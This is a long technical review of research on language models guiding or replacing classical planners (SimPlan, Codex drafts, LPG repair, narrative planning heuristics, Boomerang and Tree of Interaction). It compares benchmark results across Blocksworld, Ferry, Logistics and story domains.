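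SimPlan's ranker thus learned to imitate plans found by LAMA, a classical planner, without computing LAMA's heuristics. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a general model such as GPT-4 would perform if prompted to rank the same actions.

### Small and large problems

Hirsch and colleagues trained every ranker on small problems only and tested it on 30 new small problems and 50 large ones in each domain. In each domain they increased the number of one kind of object.

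| Domain | Objects varied | Small | Large | LAMA's average plan, small | LAMA's average plan, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | blocks | 2–5 | 11–25 | 8.3 actions | 88.5 actions |
| Ferry | cars | 2–5 | 11–25 | 11.3 | 50.2 |
| Grippers | balls | 2–5 | 11–25 | 10.1 | 52.5 |
| Depots | crates | 2–5 | 11–15 | 10.4 | 132.1 |
| Minigrid | key shapes | 1–2 | 3–8 | 19.5 | 27.3 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. They average about 12 actions for small problems and 70 for large ones, whereas the main text gives 13.5 and 357.2.

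Hirsch and colleagues compared SimPlan with five other methods. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a whole plan after seeing two solved examples. CodeLlama-34B, an open model for writing code, had the same kind of prompt but could also use the planning tool. When the model wrote an inapplicable action, the program replaced that action with the applicable one whose text was most similar. The program sampled 16 plans per problem from CodeLlama-34B.

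The third baseline was a version of Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans. Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) built the original by training CodeT5, a code model, on 14,400 solved problems per domain. It wrote valid plans for 90% of new Blocksworld problems with two to five blocks and 83% of Grippers problems. Hirsch and colleagues instead trained CodeLlama-7B on only the 100 small problems per domain that they had generated for SimPlan.

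The other two baselines used no language model. One chose applicable actions at random, and the other used greedy best-first search with a simple heuristic, the number of goals already completed.

On small problems, the methods solved these shares:

| Method | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Depots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 13% |
| CodeLlama-34B with tool | 7% | 25% | 33% | 3% | 7% |
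| Plansformer method | 96% | 80% | 90% | 53% | 93% |
| Random actions | 33% | 3% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| Counting completed goals | 25% | 63% | 76% | 43% | 16% |
| SimPlan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On large problems, most of the methods failed:

| Method | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Depots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| CodeLlama-34B with tool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
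| Plansformer method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Random actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Counting completed goals | 0% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 22% |
| SimPlan | 56% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 86% |

The perfect scores on small problems may partly reflect overlap with the training data. Katz and colleagues warn that problem generators often produce problems that differ only in the names of their objects. Hirsch and colleagues removed problems with identical starting states and goals, but that filter misses renamed copies. Blocksworld has only a few dozen structurally different problems with three blocks or fewer. The large problems are a fairer test because no training problem was that large.

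CodeLlama-34B's results show that access to the tool is not enough. Although the model could apply only valid actions, it did worse than random choice on small problems in three of the five domains. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are mainly of historical interest because Corrêa and colleagues have since found frontier models competitive with leading planners.

### Where the ranker made a difference

SimPlan's perfect scores in Ferry and Grippers are weak evidence of its ranker's quality, because the search needed no language model there. With the same tool, a search guided only by the number of completed goals solved every large Ferry problem and 96% of the large Grippers problems. The goals in these domains are independent. In Ferry, for example, delivering one car never requires moving another that has already arrived, so a search that prefers states with more deliveries will solve the problem.

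(Goal counting did worse on the small problems in both domains. One possible reason is the step limit, which depended on the difficulty of the problem for LAMA and left little room for detours on the easiest ones.)

The ranker contributed most in Blocksworld, where counting goals can mislead the search by rewarding it for stacking two blocks that it will later have to separate. Goal counting did slightly worse than random choice on small problems and solved none of the large ones, whereas SimPlan solved 56% of the large ones.

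That 56% is still modest for Blocksworld. Katz and colleagues point out that a simple two-stage procedure solves every problem in the domain without any search. It puts all the blocks on the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. For 25 blocks this takes at most 96 actions. Hirsch and colleagues print a finished plan from the large problem set that has 204 actions, because it repeatedly takes stacks apart and rebuilds them. If the ranker had learned the two-stage procedure from its small examples, it could have solved large problems with hardly any search.

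Depots combines the stacking of Blocksworld with transport between sites, and its actions take many arguments, as in `unload hoist3 crate14 truck0 distributor1`. SimPlan solved only six of the 50 large problems, but no other method solved any.

In Minigrid, the Plansformer method solved 44 large problems and SimPlan solved 43. The large problems were barely harder than the small ones, as the average plan grew only from 19.5 to 27.3 actions and random choice did no worse on them. All the problems used the same floor plan. Because both trained models could learn this map during training, Hirsch and colleagues shortened their state descriptions by leaving out the connections between places. The results therefore measure performance on new arrangements of keys and goals on a familiar map. Goal counting scored exactly the same as random choice, because the only goal is to reach one location and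 the count of achieved goals stays at zero until the robot gets there.

The Plansformer method may have scored zero in the other four domains for a reason unrelated to writing whole plans. The small Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and the large ones up to 25, so a model trained without renaming would never have seen a name such as b24. Hirsch and colleagues describe the renaming as part of SimPlan's training and do not mention it for this baseline. Pallagani and colleagues found that names matter. On another set of Blocksworld problems with different names, 66% of their model's plans were valid. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) later concluded more generally, in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, that training a language model on solved planning problems is not enough by itself.

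### The step budget and the missing planner

Hirsch and colleagues set each problem's step limit at 16 times the number of states LAMA had expanded to solve it. The factor of 16 was the number of parallel candidates in the Plansformer baseline's beam search. Each action a method predicted counted as one step, so for SimPlan each step was one call to the ranker. They also stopped every run after five minutes. They exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the step limit because they could not tell how many candidates it considered internally.

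SimPlan had a generous limit of 16 times as many expansions as LAMA had needed. LAMA has to expand at least one state for each action in its plan, so the average limit for a large Blocksworld problem was at least 1,400 expansions. SimPlan still failed on 44% of these problems, though the five-minute time limit may have stopped some runs before they reached the expansion limit.

The results do not include a classical planner such as LAMA, which would have scored 100% throughout because Hirsch and colleagues removed every problem it could not solve within ten minutes. Where LAMA failed often, they also made the problems easier. They therefore compare only methods based on language models and two simple baselines. They acknowledge that a notable efficiency gap remains between traditional planners and those built on language models. The paper does not settle what a language model adds when a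 complete formal model of the problem already exists.

*Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) directly compared an earlier system with Fast Downward by plotting the share of problems each solved against the number of states it expanded. The system used greedy best-first search guided by a graph neural network, which processes objects and the relations between them. By this measure, it scaled better than Fast Downward in four of five domains. It also beat Fast Downward overall in Blocksworld and came close in three other domains, although its code for generating successor states was orders of magnitude slower. In Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages, it failed on much larger problems and Fast Downward was far ahead.

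Katz and colleagues recommend using such counts of search effort to compare two kinds of guidance, provided that both use the same search algorithm. For SimPlan, this would mean running its search once with the ranker and once with a planner's heuristic, then counting the expansions in each run.

### Removing one part at a time

Hirsch and colleagues also tested versions of SimPlan with one part missing, on the large problems of three domains.

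| Version | Blocksworld | Ferry | Minigrid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SimPlan | 56% | 100% | 86% | 81% |
| Without hard negatives | 36% | 100% | 78% | 71% |
| Without renamed objects | 0% | 0% | 56% | 19% |
| Without updated states | 0% | 0% | 64% | 21% |

Renaming was essential in Blocksworld and Ferry, whose large problems contain many objects numbered higher than any in the original training problems. It mattered less in Minigrid, probably because most names there belong to places on the map, which stay the same.

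The last version shows how much the ranker gains from the tool's record of the state. In the complete system, the ranker receives the current state and the goal. Hirsch and colleagues trained another ranker that received the initial state, the goal and the actions taken so far, and had to infer the current state. The average fell from 81% to 21%, even though the tool still supplied the applicable actions and so prevented the ranker from choosing an impossible one.

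A list of applicable actions therefore prevents illegal moves but gives little help in choosing a good one. Whether sailing to loc2 makes sense depends on which car is aboard and where the others are. If the ranker has to reconstruct those facts from 40 earlier actions, it can make the same errors that language models made when they predicted states.

However, the test may exaggerate the effect. In Blocksworld and Ferry, the second ranker was trained on plans of about ten actions and then tested on histories several times as long. Any difficulty with unfamiliar input lengths would also have lowered its score. The Minigrid results are consistent with this, since plans there were only slightly longer than in training and the ranker still solved 64%. Minigrid also requires less reconstruction, because the latest move names the robot's current position.

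### One ranker for each domain

Hirsch and colleagues report that SimPlan performs worse as Blocksworld problems gain blocks that depend on each other, and that its encoder can read only a limited amount of text, which makes much larger problems difficult. They tested it on five domains, all of which required a formal description. SimPlan therefore cannot accept problems in ordinary language, an ability they consider an attraction of language models.

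Each ranker also works only in the domain it was trained on. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) addresses this limit with a graph neural network that receives the domain's rules as part of its input. Like SimPlan's ranker, the network learns to rank actions from LAMA's plans, but GADAR uses no language model or search. At each step, it carries out the highest-ranked applicable action.

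GADAR doesn't need renamed training problems because its network never receives any names. Instead, GADAR describes each kind of fact by its role, such as which actions require, produce or remove it. In these terms, picking up a ball and dropping it elsewhere has the same structure as a passenger boarding a lift and getting out. Mangannavar and colleagues argue that ranking suits this kind of transfer better than estimating distances to the goal, which have no common scale across domains.

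A single network trained on seven domains solved 58.3% of their test problems, almost as many as the 59.3% solved by separate networks for each domain. In domains outside its training set, it solved 22.6% of large problems on average, compared with 3.3% for random choice. It solved 68% in Visitall, where a robot has to visit every location, and between 4% and 29% in the others.

Mangannavar and colleagues suggest that a network without access to names may be unable to tell truck actions from airplane actions in Logistics. The two kinds of action have the same structure, but trucks drive within a city and airplanes fly between cities. A language model could use the words "truck" and "airplane" to distinguish them, but SimPlan was trained in one domain at a time, which doesn't show whether a language model would do so.

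## Prompted models compared with the planner's own heuristics

SimPlan's ranker had to learn each domain from LAMA's plans. A general-purpose model needs only a prompt, and it may already have learned from its training text that trucks drive and airplanes fly. But the planner already has a heuristic, which it derives from the PDDL files with little computation. The model's knowledge is useful only if it saves search beyond what this heuristic saves.

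In the earliest tests, a model wrote a whole plan instead of ranking actions. A planner then used this draft, mistakes included, as its starting point.

### Draft plans in the search queue

*PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues, 2022) used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. The prompt contained two small solved problems and a new one, but not the actions' preconditions and effects. Codex wrote one action at a time, and the program replaced any invalid action with the valid one closest in meaning.

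The program then traced the draft through the world model and put a partial plan into the queue for each step, the first containing one action, the second two, and so on. It then ran an ordinary greedy best-first search with FF's heuristic. Suppose a draft for the two-car ferry problem gets four actions right and then puts car2 back ashore at loc2. FF's heuristic gives the best score to the four-action partial plan, which needs only a crossing and an unloading to finish. The search starts from that plan, so the bad fifth action does no harm.

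Silver and colleagues ran ten problems in each of 18 domains on Pyperplan, a simple planner they chose because it was easy to modify. They compared planning with no draft, with a Codex draft, and with an equally long draft of random applicable actions.

The Codex drafts solved 22% of the problems by themselves, and none in ten of the domains. As starting points, they reduced expansions in 15 of the 18 domains, but random drafts also reduced them in 15. Codex's drafts led to fewer expansions than random drafts in ten domains and more in eight.

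| Domain | Expansions, no draft | Random draft | Codex draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 384 | 250 | 1 |
| Depot | 1,597 | 1,543 | 637 |
| Satellite | 55 | 34 | 20 |
| Logistics | 29 | 24 | 16 |
| Rovers | 62 | 22 | 52 |
| TPP (buying goods at several markets) | 1,211 | 24 | 136 |
| Woodworking | 126 | 124 | 562 |
| Average of all 18 | 566 | 452 | 370 |

In Gripper the drafts were already complete plans, so almost no search was needed. Depot, Satellite and Logistics are better evidence of useful guidance, because no Codex draft solved a problem there and the random drafts helped less. In TPP the Codex drafts reduced the search by 89%, but random actions reduced it by 98%, so the reduction is not evidence that the model's knowledge helped. Perhaps FF's heuristic gives the early states in that domain nearly equal values, and any long sequence of actions moves the search past them.

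Codex's drafts reduced the number of expansions in the search but raised the share of problems solved only from 90% to 91%. Fast Downward, a much stronger planner, solved 99% without any drafts, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it was also far faster. The five-minute limit did not include the time Codex took to write its drafts.

### Repairing a draft with LPG

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4's draft plans to the planner LPG. LPG looks for flaws in a seed plan, such as an unsatisfied precondition, and changes the plan step by step until it is valid. Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues, in *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-based Planning Policies*, illustrate this with a four-action draft whose third action is impossible. LPG replaces that action, keeps the other three and adds one at the end.

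LPG normally starts from an empty plan, which served as one control. The other was a random plan as long as GPT-4's.

| Domain | Search steps, empty seed | Random seed | GPT-4 seed | Final plan, empty seed | Final plan, GPT-4 seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 | 8.5 actions | 10.8 actions |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 | 23.7 | 32.2 |

Starting from random draft plans made LPG's search harder, while starting from GPT-4's drafts reduced the number of search steps by 44% in Blocksworld and 34% in Logistics. Drafts from InstructGPT-3, an older model, reduced it by only 8% in Blocksworld. However, the repaired plans were 27% longer in Blocksworld and 36% longer in Logistics than those LPG built from scratch.

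Some of the Blocksworld saving also came from drafts that needed no repair. GPT-4 had solved 34% of those problems outright. If LPG took no steps on them, it averaged about 13.5 on the rest, which is not far below 15.8. (The rest were probably harder than average, though, so the true saving on them may be larger than this suggests.)

### Suggesting the next event in a story

Farrell and Ware came closer to ranking actions in *Large Language Models as Narrative Planning Search Guides*. They work on narrative planning, in which a planner composes a story, for instance for a game. The author decides how the story must end, and every character needs a reason for each action, based on their own goals and beliefs, which may be mistaken. Sabre, the planner they used, looks for such a reason by searching for a plan the character could have in mind.

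The program gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the story so far, and the model generated two suggestions for what could happen next. The program converted the suggestions and all the applicable actions into vectors, and gave the lowest costs to the actions most similar to either suggestion. The search always extended the story with the lowest total cost. In one story, the model suggested that the hero walk to the market, which was impossible because the hero had to go through a crossroads first. Walking to the crossroads, the correct action, was among the closest matches, so it still received one of the lowest costs.

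The guided search visited fewer partial stories than breadth-first search on all 13 problems, for example 31 instead of 1,262 in a detective story. Farrell and Ware point out that breadth-first search, which tries all the short stories before any longer one, is easy to beat. Sabre's own search with classical heuristics visited about four million partial stories in the same problem, but it also had to search for the characters' reasons for acting, which the guided search looked up in a table that Farrell and Ware had computed beforehand.

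### Three classical heuristics

Senanayake and Ware (2025), in *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, compared a prompted model directly with three classical heuristics. All three rely on the fiction, familiar from FF, that actions never delete anything. Two of them begin by giving each fact *p* a cost:

cost(*p*) = 0 if *p* holds in the current state, and otherwise 1 + the lowest cost(pre(*a*)) of any action *a* that adds *p*

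The preconditions pre(*a*) usually contain several facts, as does the goal, and the two heuristics differ in how they combine them. The heuristic *h*⁺ adds the costs up, while *h*max takes only the largest. (Many planning researchers call the first one *h*add and reserve *h*⁺ for the length of the shortest relaxed plan.) For the first ferry state, the costs are:

| Fact | Adding (*h*⁺) | Maximum (*h*max) |
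|---|---|---|
| ferry at loc2 | 1 | 1 |
| car1 aboard | 1 | 1 |
| car2 aboard | 2 | 2 |
| car1 at loc2 | 3 | 2 |
| car2 at loc1 | 3 | 3 |
| goal (the last two facts together) | 6 | 3 |

The real plan has six actions, so *h*⁺ is right, though partly by luck. The heuristic counts the crossing to loc2 twice, once for each car, and never counts the crossing back. *h*max is too low because it leaves out the easier goal.

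The third heuristic, *h*rp, counts the actions in a relaxed plan (at least five here), as FF's heuristic does. Because a relaxed plan contains specific actions, the planner can also use it to help choose the next action.

None of these heuristics accounts for why a character acts. If a story has to end with an attack on the hero, the relaxed plan may have the hero attack himself. Senanayake and Ware expected a language model to avoid such endings and so estimate the remaining length of a story better.

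### How much of the story is left

They found the true distances by running breadth-first search for up to three days on each of 11 story problems. Heuristic search would have gone deeper, but they worried that it would favour states on which classical heuristics do well. They then sampled up to 1,000 states per problem and asked GPT-4o mini to complete the story from each one in as few actions as possible. They took the number of actions in the model's ending as its estimate of the distance.

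The comparison used four prompts. Two described the state in English and two in Sabre's formal notation. One prompt in each pair also suggested a maximum length.

Senanayake and Ware measured accuracy by mean squared error, so an estimate that is always one action off scores 1.0. Before computing the error, they multiplied each method's estimates by the factor between 0.1 and 2 that worked best for each problem. This keeps a method from scoring worse merely because its endings are consistently too long, as the model's often were. They also checked how often an ending's first action was one known to lead to a solution.

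| Problem | Error, *h*⁺ | Error, *h*max | Error, relaxed plan | Error, best prompt | First action right, relaxed plan | First action right, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 67% | 45% |
| Hospital | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 50% | 9% |
| Jailbreak | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 62% | 42% |
| Space | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 34% | 53% |
| Treasure | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 37% | 42% |
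| Secret Agent | 1.48 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 61% | 49% |

The best classical heuristic was more accurate than the best prompt on 10 of the 11 problems. The exception was Secret Agent, where only the prompts with a suggested maximum length did well, and the two prompts without one had errors of 3.6 and 5.3. The suggested maximum came from the depth of the breadth-first search, so it gave the model a hint about the answer that the classical heuristics did not have.

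The model also did worse at choosing the next action. Averaged over the problems, the relaxed plan's first action was right 49% of the time, compared with 35% for the best prompt and 24% for each of the two English prompts. The model beat the relaxed plan on three problems, but its win on Treasure means little, because the percentages there fit a sample of just 19 states, in which case the model got one more right.

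GPT-4o mini clearly did poorly as a replacement for a classical heuristic, but these results are weaker evidence about how well it can rank actions. The prompts did not list the applicable actions. In Hospital the model wrote "Treat Ross" without specifying the treatment or the room, and in Lovers it had characters give each other things while in different rooms. A planner would have ruled out such actions before the model chose. The sample also contained only states with a known solution, so it did not test whether the model could recognise a story that could not reach its goal. Senanayake and Ware did not run a search with any of the estimates, partly because waiting for the model at every state would have taken too long.

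A later paper, *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026), describes Halberd, a planner that gives a language model the list of applicable actions and has it mark those that make sense for the characters. Halberd discards the others and leaves the ordering to the relaxed-plan heuristic. With Qwen 3, a small open model, it visited about 4,300 states, compared with Sabre's 7.4 million. Much of this reduction came from replacing Sabre's nested searches for motives, so it does not measure how well the model guides an ordinary planner. Halberd still took almost five hours, compared with Sabre's three, and found only 20 of the 25 stories. Missing solutions is the usual risk of pruning. None of the four models tested found the more demanding Fantasy endings.

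### Choosing an action or describing a state on the way

*Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways a model can help when a planner gets stuck. The system first splits a problem into single goals and puts them in a workable order. Fast Downward then solves the goals one after another. The system calls DeepSeek-R1, up to ten times, only when Fast Downward runs out of time on a goal.

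In LLM4Inspire, the tool lists the applicable actions, the model picks one, the system carries it out, and Fast Downward tries again from the new state. In LLM4Predict, the model gives a few key facts describing a state that should lie between the current one and the goal. Fast Downward plans to reach that state and then continues from there.

A good intermediate state can reduce search far more than a good action can. Suppose the goal is 12 actions away and each state offers three actions. An exhaustive search has 3¹² (531,441) sequences to check. One correct action reduces this to 3¹¹ (177,147). A correct state halfway along leaves two searches of 3⁶ sequences each, or 1,458 in total.

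| Method | Blocks (50) | Logistics (42) | Depot (22) | Mystery (30) | Total (144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, optimal | 26 | 17 | 5 | 15 | 63 |
| Splitting into goals, no model | 40 | 42 | 15 | 15 | 112 |
| With LLM4Inspire | 37 | 42 | 17 | 15 | 111 |
| With LLM4Predict | 49 | 42 | 19 | 15 | 125 |

LLM4Predict helped more than the other mode, and it needed fewer model calls on the Blocks and Depot problems that both solved. But most of the improvement over Fast Downward came from splitting the problems, which involves no language model. The comparison is also uneven because Fast Downward, in its optimal configuration, must prove that no better plan exists, while the split version accepts any plan.

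LLM4Inspire, the mode closer to an action ranking, did not improve the overall results. It solved three fewer Blocks problems than the same system without a model, which is odd because the model is used only after Fast Downward has failed. Yu and colleagues do not explain this, but differences in running time near the three-minute limit may be responsible. They also say in one place that LLM4Predict works without the full method for splitting problems, although their algorithm includes it, so the model's exact contribution is uncertain.

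LLM4Inspire is a harsh test of a ranking because it carries out the chosen action at once and keeps no queue of alternatives, so a poor choice stays in the plan. LLM4Predict has a similar weakness, because a badly chosen intermediate state can undo goals already achieved. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a safer use of such predictions in *LM-Landmarks*. A language model suggests landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point, and the program checks each one against the PDDL model before the planner's heuristic uses it.

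### What happens when the names change

A classical heuristic works the same whether an action is called "pick up" or "attack". Renaming the actions therefore shows how much a model's guidance depends on what it has learned about the words.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the rules of Blocksworld but misleading names. GPT-4's draft plans no longer saved LPG any work. LPG needed 16.1 search steps when it started from them and 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. Farrell and Ware disguised one of their stories by changing a hero who wanted medicine at a cottage into a bandit who wanted dirt at a basketball court. Their guided search then visited 72 partial stories on average, up from 28.

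Silver and colleagues replaced the names in their prompts with random English words. Without the step that corrects invalid actions, the share of problems Codex solved by itself fell from 17% to 7%. In Dressed, a clothes-choosing domain they invented after Codex was trained, the share fell from 80% to zero. In Gripper it fell only from 100% to 98%, because the same five actions (pick, pick, move, drop, drop) solve every problem, and a model can copy that pattern without using the meaning of the words.

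The Mystery problems that Yu and colleagues used also have scrambled names, and neither mode solved any that the system could not solve without a model. This is weaker evidence because they did not test the same problems with ordinary names.

General knowledge therefore provides guidance that the planner lacks, but in these tests it usually helped less than what a relaxed plan extracts from the preconditions and effects. It helped most when added to a planner that kept its own search method, as with the drafts in Depot and Logistics. Seipp and colleagues (2025) did beat FF's heuristic, but they did so by having a language model write a heuristic program for each domain.

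The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Codex dates from 2021, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from 2023, GPT-4o mini from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Even Halberd's newest model, GPT-OSS, came out in August 2025. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5, but only as a planner working alone. It solved all 50 Blocks problems, one more than LLM4Predict with DeepSeek-R1, but it solved only nine of the 42 Logistics problems.

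A stronger model might well rank actions better than these did. It is still unknown whether it would beat a classical heuristic, because none of these studies made the comparison Katz and colleagues recommend, in which each guides the same search.

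## Tree of Interaction and Boomerang: guiding a search against proposing whole plans

Besides using a classical heuristic, an alternative to having a language model rank actions is to have it write the whole plan and revise it whenever the world model shows a mistake. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models*, tested GPT-4 Turbo at both ranking actions and writing whole plans, and writing whole plans worked clearly better. That result depends partly on the test's limit of very few queries to the world model.

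### When each question is expensive

A planning tool applies an action to a symbolic state almost instantly. A robot's planner may first have to compute a collision-free arm movement to check whether the action is possible, which can take minutes for complex problems. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore count queries, in which the planner submits a state and an action and the world model returns the next state or an error message.

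By this count, ordinary search is wasteful even with perfect guidance. In the two-car ferry problem, a perfect heuristic would lead the search straight through the plan's six actions, but the search would still generate every successor of the six states it expands, which takes 13 queries. Checking a finished six-action plan takes only six. Robot motion planners exploit this difference with lazy search, which assumes that every action works, finds a plan, and then checks the actions in it.

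### Tree of Interaction

Tree of Interaction adapts Tree of Thoughts, in which a language model proposes and rates steps in its own reasoning. The breadth-first version works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo receives a state, the goal and the valid actions, and chooses two of the actions.
2. The world model computes the state that each one leads to.
3. If a new state satisfies the goal, the search returns the plan.
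4. Otherwise GPT-4 Turbo rates each state separately as certain, maybe or impossible, according to how likely it is to lie on a path to the goal.
5. The search keeps the two best states and repeats the process for both.

The depth-first version expands one state at a time and drops those with poor ratings.

In Tree of Interaction, the model picks two actions instead of ranking all the applicable ones. The search is incomplete because it does not queue the others for later. Most of the guidance comes from the model's ratings of states, which act as a heuristic with only three values. The search has to use a query on each state before the model can rate it. With an action ranking, a search can instead rank the actions first, query only the best one and leave the rest in the queue.

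### Boomerang

Boomerang uses the language model as a lazy planner. GPT-4 Turbo receives the starting state, the actions valid there, the goal and a short description of the domain, which gives the form of the actions but not their full preconditions. The model writes a complete plan, and the world model carries it out until an action fails or the plan ends. If the plan doesn't reach the goal, the next prompt includes the states the plan reached and an error message, and the model writes a new plan from the starting state. Boomerang saves the answers to earlier queries, so repeating opening actions needs no new queries.

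The paper's appendix shows how both methods begin on the same Blocksworld problem. Blocks c, f, b, g and d are stacked in that order from the bottom up. Block h is on e, and block a is alone on the table. The goal is to have a on g, e on a, h on e, and b on f.

Boomerang's first plan had eight actions. It put d and h on the table, stacked e on a, and put h back on e. Every action was valid, but the plan left a on the table instead of on g. Checking the plan took eight queries. A correct plan has ten actions and can start with the same two actions, so if the next attempt were correct, Boomerang would need eight more queries, for a total of 16.

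Breadth-first Tree of Interaction would need up to 38 queries to search ten actions deep, two for the first level and four for each of the other nine.

### Results with 20 queries

The main test used the 600 Blocksworld problems from *PlanBench* (2022) and allowed 20 queries per problem. One baseline was ReAct, a common way to run a language model as an agent. The model chooses one action at a time with the whole history in its prompt, but it can act only from the latest state, so it has to undo its moves to return to an earlier one. The classical baseline was Fast Downward in the best of nine configurations.

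| Method | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan | Average queries | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomerang | 78% | 69% | 12.2 | 5.7 | 38,236 |
| Fast Downward | 63% | 63% | 14.7 | none | none |
| ReAct | 52% | 47% | 13.1 | 13.7 | 51,263 |
| Tree of Interaction, depth-first | 37% | 33% | 16.9 | 28.3 | 23,454 |
| Tree of Interaction, breadth-first | 29% | 27% | 18.0 | 39.6 | 32,163 |

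(An appendix gives Boomerang 85% and 10.7 queries on Blocksworld, without explaining the difference.)

Tree of Interaction made many more model calls than Boomerang but used fewer tokens, because its prompts contain no history. With depth-first search, it cost about $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.38 for Boomerang, but Boomerang cost less per solved problem, at about $0.49 compared with $0.63. A limit on model calls, like the one in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026), would also have favoured Boomerang.

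Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran 100 problems in each of three other domains. Robotouille is a cooking simulator in which a robot must manage several tasks and waiting times. It has no PDDL description, so Fast Downward could not run on it.

| Domain | Boomerang | Tree of Interaction, depth-first | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| Grippers | 89% | 31% | 13% |
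| Robotouille | 57% | 17% | not applicable |

In Grippers, many actions are applicable in each state, and Fast Downward uses queries on all of them. Tree of Interaction tries only two, which probably explains why it did better there.

### Forgetting what earlier failures taught

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute Boomerang's success to how quickly it adapts to feedback. Tree of Interaction doesn't carry feedback from one prompt to the next, because each prompt describes only one state and the goal. If several branches fail for the same reason, later prompts don't include that information, and the model may keep choosing among states in the same dead end.

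The example with eight blocks shows how this can begin. GPT-4 Turbo chose two actions, picking up a and taking d off g. Picking up a is premature because it fills the robot's hand while d still covers g. The model still rated the resulting state "maybe". Its explanation was that getting b onto f would take significant rearrangement, although b was already there. From this state the robot can only put a back down or stack it on d or h, both of which have to move later. The search tries two of these three actions, so at least one of them puts a on a block that has to move. If the search later reaches another state with a in the hand and d on g, the model will judge it without any information that this branch failed.

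One depth-first run opened several branches and made hardly any progress. The project's web page, *llms for planning*, shows a breadth-first run that "cycles excessively". A better search procedure could prevent some of this. SimPlan records every state it generates and skips those it has already seen, whereas Tree of Interaction's published algorithm keeps no such record.

Memory alone is not enough, however. ReAct keeps the whole history in its prompt but still got stuck in a cycle on a problem that needed 12 actions. It picked up a red block that belonged at the bottom of a stack, apparently to slide it under the others, then put it down, and repeated this until it ran out of queries. A variant called ReAct-Select could return to any earlier state but almost always continued from the latest one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried Reflexion, which resembles ReAct but restarts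 from the beginning when it detects a cycle. It did better than ReAct but worse than Boomerang, and it often got stuck in cycles again after restarting.

Boomerang also gets several attempts at a complete plan, which could help even without feedback. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of feedback in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. They had GPT-4 write whole plans for 100 problems in each of two domains, and a validator checked every plan.

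| What GPT-4 received after a wrong plan | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 40% | 4% |
| Its earlier plans, marked wrong | 60% | 10% |
| Its earlier plans and the first error in each | 87% | 8% |
| Its earlier plans and every error | 83% | 6% |
| The original prompt again, 15 attempts in all | 68% | 9% |
| The original prompt again, 25 attempts in all | 72% | 14% |

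In ordinary Blocksworld, fresh attempts account for much of the improvement, but reporting the first error did 19 percentage points better than 15 fresh attempts. This supports the view that Boomerang learns from feedback. Telling the model only that its plans were wrong worked less well than fresh attempts. In Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are misleading, error reports gave no advantage over fresh attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not test Boomerang with disguised names. Its prompt leaves the model to infer most of the rules, so misleading names might hurt its performance badly.

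GPT-4 Turbo also needed little feedback for many of the Blocksworld problems. With revised prompts, its success rate with a single answer was 12 to 15 percentage points higher than ReAct's with 20 queries. The comparison is not quite fair, because one revision let the model use "pick up" for a block on top of another, where the standard rules require "unstack".

Other researchers have kept the search and added memory to it. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* describes a system that extracts facts from each finished attempt and uses them to propose actions and score states. In *SPIRAL*, Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues make the opposite case to Boomerang's, arguing that models that follow a single line of reasoning struggle to recover from early mistakes. They combine tree search with reflection.

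### How much the limit decides

With 20 queries, breadth-first Tree of Interaction can get at most six actions deep. It uses 18 queries on the first five levels and has two left for the sixth. Many of the problems need longer plans, as results from *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024) show. That paper tested Llama-3.1-70B on the same benchmark, once with RAP's Monte Carlo tree search and once reasoning step by step without search. (The paper's percentages imply the numbers of problems given here.)

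| Length of shortest plan | Problems | With tree search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 98% | 62% |
| 4 | 86 | 90% | 29% |
| 6 | 155 | 78% | 34% |
| 8 | 153 | 47% | 17% |
| 10 | 113 | 19% | 19% |
| 12 | 46 | 11% | 22% |

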